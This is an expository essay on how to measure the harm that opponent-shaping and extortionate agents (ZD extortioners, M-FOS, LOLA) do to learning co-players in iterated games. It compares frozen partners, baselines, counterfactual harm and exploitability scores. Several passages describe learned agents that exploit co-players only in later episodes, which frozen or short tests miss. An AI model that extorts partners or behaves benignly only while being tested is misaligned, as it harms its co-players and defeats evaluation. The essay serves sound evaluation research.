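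Most learners adjust more than one number and could in principle get stuck along the way. Press and Dyson tried an extortioner with a factor of 5 against ten learners that differed in how easily they could change each part of their policy. All ten ended up cooperating fully, with payoffs of 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the learner. Chen and Zinger later proved that this always happens in games like this one. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) explains that the proof requires the sum of the payoffs for defecting alone and cooperating alone to be more than twice the payoff for mutual defection and less than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. Here the sum is 5, which lies between 2 and 6. Every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising then ends at the highest payoff available against the extortioner.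 *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) proves a similar result for games in which later rounds count for less.

The result depends on the payoff table. Mirani and McAvoy tried a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 4, 0, 5 and 3, where the sum is too low for the proof to apply. They ran learners from 100 random starting policies against each of 100 ZD strategies. Every strategy left some learners in mutual defection, about 15% on average. Strategies outside the ZD family can trap learners even with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Against one such strategy, about 61% of starting policies led the learner to a payoff of 1.06 when it could have had 2.57. A test that runs one learner from one starting policy may therefore give an unrepresentative result.

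People don't always change their play in the direction that raises their own payoff either. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 volunteers play 60 rounds each against a computer program. Those who faced an extortioner cooperated in 34% of rounds, against 68% for those who faced a generous program that offered similar incentives to cooperate. Volunteers lost money by not cooperating, but against extortioners with a factor of 3, each cent they gave up took about 2.6 cents from the program. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. After a period of learning, they cooperated with extortioners about as often as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners earned more than they would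 have from mutual cooperation. I suspect that both the extra time and knowing there was nobody to punish played a part.

### What frozen partners show

Suppose a tester pairs the same extortioner with three frozen co-players. A simple baseline is what each co-player would earn against tit-for-tat instead.

| Co-player | Extortioner's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Co-player's payoff with tit-for-tat instead | Harm |
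|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 | 1.09 |
| Naive learner, after learning | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 | 1.09 |

The extortioner and tit-for-tat both score 1 in the long run, because tit-for-tat makes their long-run scores equal and the only point on the extortioner's line with equal scores is (1, 1). The extortioner occasionally defects, tit-for-tat copies the defection, and once both have defected in the same round, neither cooperates again. If the match begins with mutual cooperation, they take about nine rounds on average to reach that point, so both would score more than 1 in a short match.

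The measured harm is the same with the frozen unconditional cooperator as with the learner, but only because the cooperator already has a policy equivalent to the one the learner ends up with. To choose the right frozen partner, the tester would have to know what policy a learner would end up with, which the test was supposed to determine.

Averaging over the panel doesn't solve the problem. The average harm across the three frozen partners is 1.03, which happens to be close to the learner's 1.09. If the tester adds a second defector, the average falls to 0.77, and if the fourth partner is another tit-for-tat player it rises to 1.27. The extortioner is the same in every case. (The baseline matters too. If the tester had instead compared the learner with one of two naive learners stuck in mutual defection, it would appear to have gained 0.91.)

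A much larger panel can be just as misleading. Knight, Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 204 strategies with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 (*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2024). An extortioner with a factor of 3 averaged 1.81 per round and came 202nd. The strategy that always defects came 203rd, also with 1.81 after rounding, while tit-for-tat averaged 2.64. If the linear relation held throughout, the extortioner's co-players averaged about 1.27.

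Against a naive learner, the same extortioner would earn 3.73 per round, about twice its tournament score. From the tournament scores, a tester would probably conclude that extortion is much the same as plain defection and does its user little good. Knight and colleagues also conclude that unconditional extortion is self-defeating, which fairly describes how it does against those 204 strategies, many of which retaliate.

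Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, warn that most results in this field come from small and somewhat arbitrary sets of opponents, and use 195 strategies instead. The larger set makes a ranking less sensitive to the choice of any one opponent. It doesn't show what a learner would do, because none of the frozen strategies update between matches, however many are added.

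### How frozen tests understate harm

The simplest problem is that a frozen partner may never adopt a policy that the agent can exploit. The permanent defector shows no harm in the table because it never cooperates. The naive learner may start with the same policy, but the extortioner's responses make cooperation profitable, so the learner adopts a policy that gives the extortioner three quarters of the combined surplus.

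Agents trained to shape others learn strategies of this kind without being programmed to. Meulemans and colleagues found that the ZD formula closely fitted the policies their agents had learned against naive learners, but fitted random policies badly. Lu and colleagues trained their shaper, M-FOS, against a co-player that could see the shaper's next policy and work out a near-perfect response before each episode. Unable to get ahead of the co-player's adaptation, M-FOS settled on something close to ZD extortion. It averaged −0.71 per round, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −2. If the co-player was cooperating fully, that score corresponds to an extortion factor of about 3.

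Tests against frozen co-players can also miss behaviour that takes several episodes to develop. The fixed extortioner follows the same policy in every episode, but many shapers change their policy over time. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to play 20 episodes of 10 rounds each against naive learners. Defection was rare in the early episodes, and the agents exploited the learners' cooperation towards the end. A tester who ran only the first episode would see little defection. Running all 20 episodes against a frozen partner could miss the exploitation too, because the partner never becomes more cooperative and so the agent may never start exploiting it.

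Tournament rules often exclude this kind of behaviour. In the tournament described in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017), players carry no acquired state from one match to the next. This rule makes sense for comparing strategies within a match, but it also prevents players from learning across matches and from exploiting each other's learning.

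The third kind of harm appears only after the co-player has left. Miyagawa and colleagues show that a learner that can no longer improve against an extortioner cooperates on the first move, after mutual cooperation, and after a round in which it cooperated and the extortioner defected. It has learned to keep cooperating with a partner that has just taken advantage of it, a habit that a learner trained with tit-for-tat doesn't need. As Mirani and McAvoy point out, if the other player always answers mutual cooperation with more cooperation, a learner can usually sustain cooperation by doing the same.

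The difference matters when the learner meets a new partner. Against a permanent defector, the learner trained by the extortioner cooperates every round and earns 0 until it relearns. A learner that picked up tit-for-tat in training loses 1 point in the first round and then defects too. The score of 1.91 against the extortioner doesn't include this later loss, and no test with a frozen partner could reveal it, because a frozen partner's policy doesn't change. Matches held after training, like those of Garcia Segura and colleagues, do reflect changes that training left in the learner's weights. But a tester would need to pair the learner with a different partner afterwards to find out whether those changes also hurt it elsewhere.

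### How frozen tests overstate harm

The test instead overstates harm when the frozen partner is easier to exploit than a learner would be. For example, a fixed cooperator paired with an agent that always defects earns 0 per round for as long as the test lasts. The tester would compare this with the mutual-defection baseline of 1 per round and record a harm of 1.

A co-player that learns avoids most of the harm by learning to defect. If it cooperates with probability y, its payoff against the defector is 1 − y, so each update reduces y. With a step size of 0.1, a learner that starts out always cooperating earns 0 in the first episode, 0.1 in the second, and 1 from the eleventh onwards. Its average over 100 episodes is 0.945, so the measured harm is about 0.06, compared with 1 for a frozen co-player that always cooperates.

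How much the frozen test overstates the harm depends on how long the trial runs. If the tester had stopped after ten episodes, the same learner would have averaged 0.45 and the harm would have been 0.55. Most of that harm occurs while the learner is still learning to defect, which happens only once, while the frozen cooperator keeps losing the full amount in every episode.

Testing against frozen tit-for-tat also overstates harm in the extortion example. The frozen player earns 1 because it punishes every defection and never resumes cooperating after mutual defection. A learner that began with the same policy could find that cooperating more raises its payoff, even on bad terms, and would end with 1.91. Measured against the tit-for-tat baseline in the table, the harm is 2 for the frozen player and 1.09 for the learner. The learner loses less because it gives in to the extortioner, which then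 earns 3.73 instead of 1.

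## Choosing the baseline for a co-player's loss

The extorted learner earns 1.09 less per round than it would under mutual cooperation and 0.91 more than it would under mutual defection, so whether the extortioner appears to have hurt or helped it depends on the baseline.

The same problem comes up when people exploit each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no sale but worse off than with a sale at a fair price. According to the entry, the choice of comparison probably doesn't matter much for the moral verdict. But when a test reports a single harm figure, that choice determines whether the figure is positive or negative.

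### Two averages for the same learner

We can write harm as the difference between two expected average payoffs:

$$H_b=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i\in W}u_i^{\,b}\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i\in W}u_i^{A}\Big]$$

Here u_i^A is the learner's payoff per round in episode i when it plays with the evaluated agent A, and u_i^b is its payoff in that episode under the baseline b. W is the set of n episodes that the tester counts. 𝔼 averages over all randomness, including the starting policies and both players' moves. If H is positive, the learner does worse with the evaluated agent than under the baseline.

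Both terms must describe the same learner, with the same learning rule, step size and range of starting policies. Its policy will develop differently in the two cases, and that is part of what the test measures.

The learner's own payoff at the start of the trial is a poor baseline, although using it saves a run. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which measures the side effects of agents in simulated worlds, explains that a starting-state baseline needs no computation but counts everything that would have changed anyway as the agent's doing. With a co-player that learns, that includes changes the learner would have gone through without the agent. SafeLife instead simulates the world many times without the agent's actions and compares the range of results with the range when the agent acts. Learners also vary from run to run, so one run with each partner isn't enough.

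### Losses during the trial, at its end and afterwards

The choice of episodes can also change the sign of the measured loss. Suppose each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The extorted learner adjusts only its overall rate of cooperation, starts by always defecting and uses a step size of 0.1. The baseline is two such learners playing each other, and both always defect. After 20 episodes, the tester moves the extorted learner to a new partner that always defects.

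| Episodes counted | Learner trained with the extortioner | Learner trained with its copy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 episodes of the trial | 1.68 | 1 | −0.68 |
| The last episode of the trial | 1.91 | 1 | −0.91 |
| The next ten episodes, with a permanent defector | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 |

The learner gains while the extortioner is there and loses after it has gone, because it has learned to cooperate with anyone.

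M-FOS, the shaper of Lu and colleagues, exploits a naive learner only after making it cooperative. An average over the whole trial therefore understates the learner's later loss, because it includes the harmless early episodes. The scores that Garcia Segura and colleagues took after training leave out what the learner gained or lost during training.

The loss at the end of the trial is the best guide if the two agents will stay together for a long time, and the loss over the whole trial is the best guide if they won't. To measure the loss after the trial, the tester needs a second learner that trained under the baseline, so that both learners can be compared with the same new partner. The baseline for this measurement therefore can't be a fixed number, such as the payoff for mutual cooperation, because there would be no second learner to test.

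### Replacing the evaluated agent with another partner

For the baseline, researchers most often pair the learner with a copy of itself. Garcia Segura and colleagues, for example, train two language-model learners with identical settings, then replace one with the shaper and keep the other's settings unchanged. The two runs differ only in the learner's partner, and the baseline is also what these learners would earn if the evaluated agent had never joined them.

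Lu and colleagues provide the same comparison for the Coin Game, where a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, and the other player loses 2 points if the coin is the other player's colour. An episode lasts 16 moves, and the co-player is a naive learner that uses PPO.

| Pair | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and PPO | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| M-FOS and PPO | 44.26 | −24.62 |
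| M-FOS and M-FOS | 20.56 | 20.56 |

The PPO learner scores 28.87 points less against M-FOS than against a copy of itself. The scores have no stated unit, but a player can't collect 44 points in a 16-move episode, so they must cover more than one episode. If they are totals for a full trial of 16 episodes, or 256 moves, the loss is about 0.11 points per move.

In theory, two players who take every coin average zero. If the baseline were zero instead of the measured 4.25, the loss would be 24.62.

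The own-copy baseline fails when a learner scores very badly against its copy. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, both drivers get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −100. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each. The two payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so the pair must have crashed in about 86% of rounds.

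A LOLA agent does so badly against its own copy that, by this baseline, almost any partner seems to help it. When M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, a LOLA agent facing it averaged −1.5. That counts as a gain of 84.46 points per round over the baseline, even though M-FOS was exploiting the LOLA agent and scored 0.5. The baseline is also fragile. Willi and colleagues found that whether two LOLA agents crash depends on a detail of how they calculate payoffs, and that detail could move the baseline by more than 80 points.

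A tester can avoid this problem by choosing a named *reference agent* and pairing every learner with it. This also suits a practical choice between two products, because the reference can be the one already in use. Lu and colleagues' results for the prisoner's dilemma show how much the measured harm depends on the baseline. A naive learner averages −2.14 with M-FOS, −1.98 with a copy of itself, −1.52 with LOLA and −1.28 with M-MAML, a method that learns a good starting policy and then updates it like a naive learner. The harm done by M-FOS is therefore 0.16 relative to the copy, 0.62 relative to LOLA and 0.86 relative to M-MAML.

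A harmful reference agent makes other harmful agents look acceptable. In the extreme case, a developer that used the current version of its own agent as the reference would measure no harm from that version, however much its co-players lost.

### Taking a payoff from the game itself

Mutual cooperation is the most demanding of the usual baselines. In the prisoner's dilemma it comes straight from the payoff table, so it needs no extra runs, and it shows how much the learner has missed. But the learner might never have reached that payoff with any realistic partner. In the game with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, an agent that always defects has a harm of 2 under this baseline, even among learners that would have defected on each other without it.

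Many games also have more than one way to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but disagree about the composer.

| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

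Going to either concert together is a cooperative outcome. Bach gives the higher total payoff, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and a shared coin toss between them gives the highest product of expected payoffs. The second player's baseline is therefore 1, 2 or 1.5, depending on which of these principles the tester prefers, and more data can't settle that choice. If the evaluated agent always insists on Bach and the learner gives in, the harm is 0, 1 or 0.5, respectively.

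The lowest of the usual baselines is the largest payoff that the learner can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) calls this the safety value. It is the payoff for mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and −1 in Chicken, where a driver can guarantee that much by swerving.

Falling below the safety value is strong evidence of harm, because the learner would have done better by ignoring its partner. M-FOS keeps a naive learner 0.14 below this value in the prison version of the prisoner's dilemma. A naive learner also falls below it in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Each player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random, but a naive learner averages −0.20 against M-FOS.

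Some of that loss reflects the learner's own weakness. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning* cites a standard that a learner should average close to its safety value against any opponent, and a naive learner fails to meet it. The larger problem is that this baseline misses any harm that leaves the learner above its safety value, including all of the harm in the extortion example. How low the safety value is depends on the game. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (2011) proves that, apart from some special cases, the safety value in a two-player game with two actions each equals an equilibrium payoff whenever the safest strategy is a random mixture, as it is in matching pennies. In larger games like the Coin Game, the tester would have to work out how well a player can do against a partner whose only aim is to hurt it.

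### Best replies to the behaviour the learner met

A tester with only the log of one trial can measure the learner's loss as *external regret*, which is the payoff of the best fixed choice against the partner's recorded moves, minus the payoff the learner got. This requires no second run and no assumption about what another partner would have done.

However, this baseline assumes the partner would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. Suppose a learner cooperates with tit-for-tat in every round and earns 3 per round. Tit-for-tat's recorded moves are all cooperative, and defecting against that fixed list would have earned 5 per round, so the measured loss is 2 per round. But tit-for-tat would have retaliated against defection, and a patient learner could not have done better than by cooperating.

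This baseline can also understate the loss. If the learner and tit-for-tat are stuck in mutual defection, tit-for-tat's recorded moves are all defections and the measured loss is 0, even though the learner could have earned 3 in almost every round by starting to cooperate. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, using payoffs of 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. Players who minimise external regret end up with 0.2, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 even though their regret grows every round.

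*Policy regret* corrects the error by including the partner's reactions. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines it for a partner whose policy depends on the learner's last m policies. Such a partner settles into a fixed response once the learner has kept one policy for m episodes. Policy regret compares the learner's payoff with the best it could have earned by keeping one policy and facing the partner's fixed response to it. Liu and colleagues let the alternative policy change over time. They prove that this regret grows in proportion to the length of play in the worst case, so they study players that behave similarly after similar histories.

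The two kinds of regret can conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, 2018) shows that in some settings any sequence of play that scores well on one must score badly on the other, although the conflict disappears when the partner is self-interested and uses a suitable learning algorithm. Low regret also doesn't guarantee a high payoff. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that a learner that minimizes a stricter form of regret may earn less against another learner, because its actions affect what the other learns.

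Neither kind of regret is a good main measure of harm. Both replace the learner's behaviour and keep the evaluated agent, so they measure how much the learner could have gained by playing better. A learner that has found its best response to an extortioner has no policy regret. Policy regret is still useful alongside another baseline, because it shows how much of a loss a better learner could have avoided.

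### The shaper's gain is a different number

Papers on opponent shaping tend to emphasise how much the shaper earns, but a high score implies an equally large loss for the co-player only if the two payoffs always add up to the same total. The following comparison uses Lu and colleagues' scores, starting with two identical learners and replacing one of them with M-FOS.

| Game | Co-player | Change for the player that M-FOS replaces | Change for the co-player |
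|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Naive learner | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Naive learner | +1.47 | −0.16 |
| Coin Game | PPO learner | +40.01 | −28.87 |
| Chicken | LOLA (M-FOS learns its opening policy) | +86.46 | +84.46 |

In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is about nine times the loss, because most of the gain comes from the learner cooperating more. In Chicken, both players gain because they stop crashing.

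The pair's total reward is no better a substitute for measuring the co-player's loss. In the Coin Game, the total rises from 8.50 to 19.64 when M-FOS is introduced, so a tester who tracked only that number would report an improvement. A co-player can also lose when the evaluated agent gains nothing. For example, if an agent always defects against tit-for-tat, each player gets about 1 per round instead of the 3 each could have had.

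### Counterfactual harm

The formula compares averages, so gains for some co-players can cancel out losses for others. Suppose an agent raises half of its co-players from 1 point to 2 and lowers the other half from 1 to 0. The average is still 1, so H is zero, even though half of the co-players lost their only point.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, separate the two effects. For each case they compare the actual outcome with what would have happened, in the same circumstances, if the agent had taken a stated default action. Harm counts only the cases that would have turned out better:

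$$h=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;U_{\text{default}}-U_{\text{actual}}\}\big]$$

Benefit covers the cases that would have turned out worse under the baseline. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected payoff equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so H is expected harm minus expected benefit, as they define them.

"Counterfactual Harm" gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. The first never kills anyone who would have survived without it, so its harm is zero. The second kills a fifth of the half who would have survived, which gives a harm of 0.1.

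A doctor can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so Richens and colleagues need a causal model to estimate harm. But a tester with a simulator can start the same learner from the same policy with the evaluated agent and with the baseline partner, repeat both runs several times, and see which starting policies lead to a loss. This comparison works only for baselines that replace the partner.

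The main objection to counterfactual accounts of harm is that they count no harm when something equally bad would have happened anyway. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. On the simple counterfactual account, the heart attack did him no harm. The own-copy baseline has the same weakness. An agent that defects on a learner in every round gets a harm of zero if a copy of the learner, in the agent's place, would also have defected in every round.

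Beckers and colleagues also object that the simple account can't tell harming someone from failing to benefit them. They propose a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action is harmful only if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have led to something better. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed where tips are customary and not harmed where they aren't. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) turns this into an amount, which for a single alternative is

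$$\max\{0,\ \min(d,\,u')-u\}$$

where u is the actual utility, u′ the utility under the alternative and d the default. For the extorted learner, u is 1.91 and tit-for-tat would have given it a u′ of 3. If it could expect only mutual defection, d is 1 and the harm is 0. If it could expect mutual cooperation, d is 3 and the harm is 1.09.

Richens and colleagues reply that their definition already handles such cases, because a question about harm includes the choice of default action. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, we can hold Eve's behaviour fixed and ask how much Bob lost from Alice's robbery alone. They also give cases where Beckers and colleagues' definition attributes harm to people who intuitively did none.

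A copy or a reference agent is a default action, and mutual cooperation and the safety value are default utilities. This dispute matters less to a tester than the fact that neither side gives a general rule for choosing the default. Both sides consider the need to state the default a strength of their definition. The choice depends on what the learner was entitled to expect, which a test can't measure.

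### What to publish when the baselines disagree

Lu and colleagues report enough scores to calculate the harm under four baselines. In the table below, M-MAML is the reference agent, and positive numbers are losses per round.

| Learner and evaluated agent | Learner's payoff | Own copy | Reference agent | Mutual cooperation | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner with M-FOS, prisoner's dilemma | −2.14 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
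| Naive learner with LOLA, prisoner's dilemma | −1.52 | −0.46 | 0.24 | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| Naive learner with M-FOS, Chicken | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| LOLA with M-FOS, Chicken | −1.5 | −84.46 | 1.90 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

M-FOS harms a naive learner under all four baselines in both games, so a tester can report the harm without qualification and give its range. Whether LOLA harms a naive learner depends on the baseline. The learner does better than it would with a copy of itself but worse than it would with a more generous partner. A report should state both results in one sentence and name the baselines. Averaging the four numbers would give −0.05, making it look as if LOLA has almost no effect.

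The last row is different because three baselines show a loss and the fourth shows an enormous gain. The tester should doubt the fourth baseline, because that gain comes from a payoff of −85.96. A reader can spot this only if the report includes the payoffs as well as the differences between them.

A useful report would give the payoff table, the episodes counted, and the learner's average payoff with the evaluated agent and under each baseline. If the tester has matched runs, the report should also give the share of learners that lost and their average loss. The tester should choose the main baseline before seeing any results, since almost any agent will look harmless under at least one of them. A copy of the learner is a sensible default, provided the two don't do unusually badly together. If the learner falls below its guaranteed payoff, the tester should report that prominently, whatever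 the other baselines show.

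## What exploitability scores measure

Much research on game-playing agents reports exploitability, which is how much players could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. A high score means that at least one player is missing out on a gain, but that player may be the agent doing the harm. Exploitability is therefore not a measure of harm, although its name suggests one.

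### From one player's incentive to a score

Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, a widely used software library for games, build the score from each player's *incentive to deviate*:

$$\delta_i(\pi)=u_i(b_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)$$

Here π is the full set of policies, u_i is player i's expected payoff, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies and b_i is a best response to them. The incentive is never negative, and it is zero for every player only at a Nash equilibrium. *NashConv* adds up the incentives, and exploitability divides the sum by the number of players, n:

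$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=\sum_i\delta_i(\pi),\qquad \text{Exploitability}(\pi)=\frac{\text{NashConv}(\pi)}{n}$$

Suppose two players play matching pennies, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The player who wins when the coins match shows heads 70% of the time, and the other player shows heads half the time. Both average 0. The second player could average 0.4 by always showing tails, while the first can't gain by changing strategy. NashConv is therefore 0.4 and exploitability is 0.2.

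Papers use different formulas for exploitability, so two of them can report scores that differ by a factor of two for identical play. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, uses the largest incentive any one player has to deviate, which would be 0.4 here, and notes that the traditional definition covers only two-player zero-sum games.

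### Why the score suits two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so the current payoffs cancel when we add the two incentives:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi)=u_1(b_1,\pi_2)+u_2(\pi_1,b_2)$$

The first term depends only on player 2's policy, and the second only on player 1's. Each policy therefore has its own score, regardless of its opponent. In the example, the entire 0.4 comes from the first player's preference for heads.

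An equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that the most player 1 can guarantee itself is also the least to which player 2 can hold it, and this payoff is called the value of the game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) shows that an equilibrium policy earns at least this value against any opponent, so someone who plays equilibrium policies from both seats cannot lose on average. The guarantee holds in every episode, so it also protects against an opponent that learns or shapes. A policy's exploitability is how far its payoff against the worst-case opponent falls below the value of the game.

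As Schmid explains, these properties do not hold in other games. Different equilibria can have different payoffs, and players who each follow a different equilibrium can both do badly. In the concert game, going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both equilibria, but if the players go to different concerts, they both get nothing.

### Scores that fall as the harm rises

In the prisoner's dilemma, we can learn little from the score about a co-player's loss. The table below uses the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 and gives averages per round over a long match between patient players. The extortioner uses a factor of 3.

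| Evaluated agent | Co-player | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Agent's incentive | Co-player's incentive | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Extortioner | Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |
| Always defects | Always cooperates | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

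Two permanent defectors and two tit-for-tat players all have a perfect exploitability score of zero, but the co-player earns 1 in the first pair and 3 in the second.

Full cooperation is already the co-player's best response to the extortioner, so the co-player's incentive to change strategy is zero. The extortioner could earn 5 instead of 3.73 by defecting every round, so its incentive is 1.27. The score comes entirely from the extortioner's incentive and doesn't include the co-player's loss, which is 1.09 compared with what it would earn against tit-for-tat.

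In the last three rows, the co-player's policy is the same and only the evaluated agent changes. The harm to the co-player, measured against the payoff tit-for-tat would have given it, rises from 0 to 1.09 to 3, while NashConv falls from 2 to 1.27 to 1. A tester who took a low score as a sign of safety would rank the three agents in the reverse of the correct order. Dividing NashConv by two or using only the largest incentive to deviate would give the same ranking.

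Outside two-player zero-sum games, an exploitability score describes a set of policies, so it makes little sense to give one agent's score without naming its partner. Tit-for-tat, for example, scores 0 with one partner and 2 with another.

### Training a new opponent against the agent

Computing an exact best response requires visiting every position in the game, which is impossible in games like two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train an opponent instead. They freeze the agent's policy, which turns the game into an ordinary single-player learning problem, and use reinforcement learning and search to find a policy that beats it. The trained opponent's payoff then replaces the best response's payoff in the formula.

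In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, the neural-network version of Timbers and colleagues' method found between 86% and 93% of the exact NashConv. Against a poker policy that calls every bet, the method found only 69% of the true score. In large games nobody knows the exact score, and the estimate is only a lower bound because a better-trained opponent might have won more. In chess, the opponent trained by the method beat an early version of an agent but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no successes to learn from. A failed attempt to exploit an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent can't be exploited.

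Some researchers take precautions against weak trained opponents. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents by different methods and keeps the best result. *NashDreamer* (2026) flags a case where the trained opponent earned less than the policy it was supposed to improve on. That would imply a negative incentive to deviate, which is impossible, so the training budget must have been too small.

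In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon. They froze four agents, the strongest from training with 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams of Pokémon. The new opponent started with a policy that imitated human players, and its highest win rate was the exploitability score. After 3 million training steps, it won about 100% of its games against all four agents.

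That result shows that all four have serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show which are stronger. When both used a team they had trained on, the one-team agent beat the 30-team agent in 92% of games. It also won games against a player who had qualified for the World Championships. Timbers and colleagues had foreseen this problem, which arises because a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play gets the same score as one that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training the opponent needs before it starts winning.

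This procedure pairs a learning co-player with a fixed agent, but it uses the learner's success to measure the agent's weakness, not to test for harm to the learner. The tester chooses the learner's starting policy, algorithm and training budget to make it win, and has no baseline for what it would have earned with another partner. Because the agent is frozen, it also cannot respond to the learner's progress from one episode to the next, unlike M-FOS.

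If the tester checked only whether a new opponent could outscore the agent, the extortioner would look robust, because its surplus is always three times its opponent's. But if the tester compared the learner's final payoff in the same training run with what it could have earned against tit-for-tat, they would find that the learner lost 1.09.

### Doesn't one side's loss equal the other's gain?

A defender of exploitability scores could reply that the prisoner's dilemma is an unfair example. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains, so a score based on gains should also measure losses.

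The totals match, but exploitability is what the evaluated agent would lose to the opponent best able to exploit it, while harm is what a particular co-player loses to the evaluated agent.

In Lu and colleagues' matching pennies experiments, M-FOS wins 0.20 per round from a naive learner. An equilibrium player, which shows heads or tails with equal probability, would win nothing on average, because its coin matches half the time whatever the learner does. LOLA wins only 0.02 from a naive learner, since it drifts towards the equilibrium to avoid being exploited.

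M-FOS wins by keeping the learner's strategy changing. Suppose M-FOS wins when the coins match and shows mostly heads. The learner then shifts towards tails, and M-FOS can switch to tails before the learner adjusts. The learner's next update moves it back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

M-FOS has to depart from random play to win anything, and a best response could exploit each departure. If a tester froze M-FOS's policy in a winning episode and trained an opponent against it, the opponent would beat it, so M-FOS would get a worse exploitability score than the equilibrium player.

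In this case the more harmful agent gets the worse score, but we can't rely on that. An agent that always shows heads gets the worst possible score, even though a learner soon wins 1 per round from it. To make the score reflect shaping, a tester would have to treat whole learning algorithms as the strategies and measure regret at an equilibrium of that larger game.

Co-players can still lose to a policy with an exploitability score of zero. Equilibrium policies often beat weak opponents, though they usually win less than they could. Timbers and colleagues tested a near-equilibrium policy against a weak agent in Leduc poker, and the policy won only 30% of what was available.

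Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker agent to win more from its opponents by reading the record of earlier hands. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the standard unit of betting) from a group of weak opponents. When the researchers hid the record from the same network, it won 0.54. The full agent also nearly broke even against an equilibrium policy, so a match against that policy would reveal little about the agent's winnings against weaker players.

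None of the test opponents learn. One opponent in a smaller poker game switches between two styles, but on a fixed schedule of every 50 hands. The experiment shows that the agent can exploit habits, but it doesn't test whether the agent can shape an opponent that learns.

### What the score is still good for

Exploitability remains the right measure of how well an agent performs against opponents that adapt to it. In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) compared two versions of a Pokémon agent with the same neural network. The first computes an approximate equilibrium at each decision, and the second uses a search method that doesn't. The two were almost even when they played each other, with the second winning 51.7% of 2,048 games. But an opponent that could see the agent's strategy and the hidden information won 83.6% of games against the second version and only 49.6% against the first.

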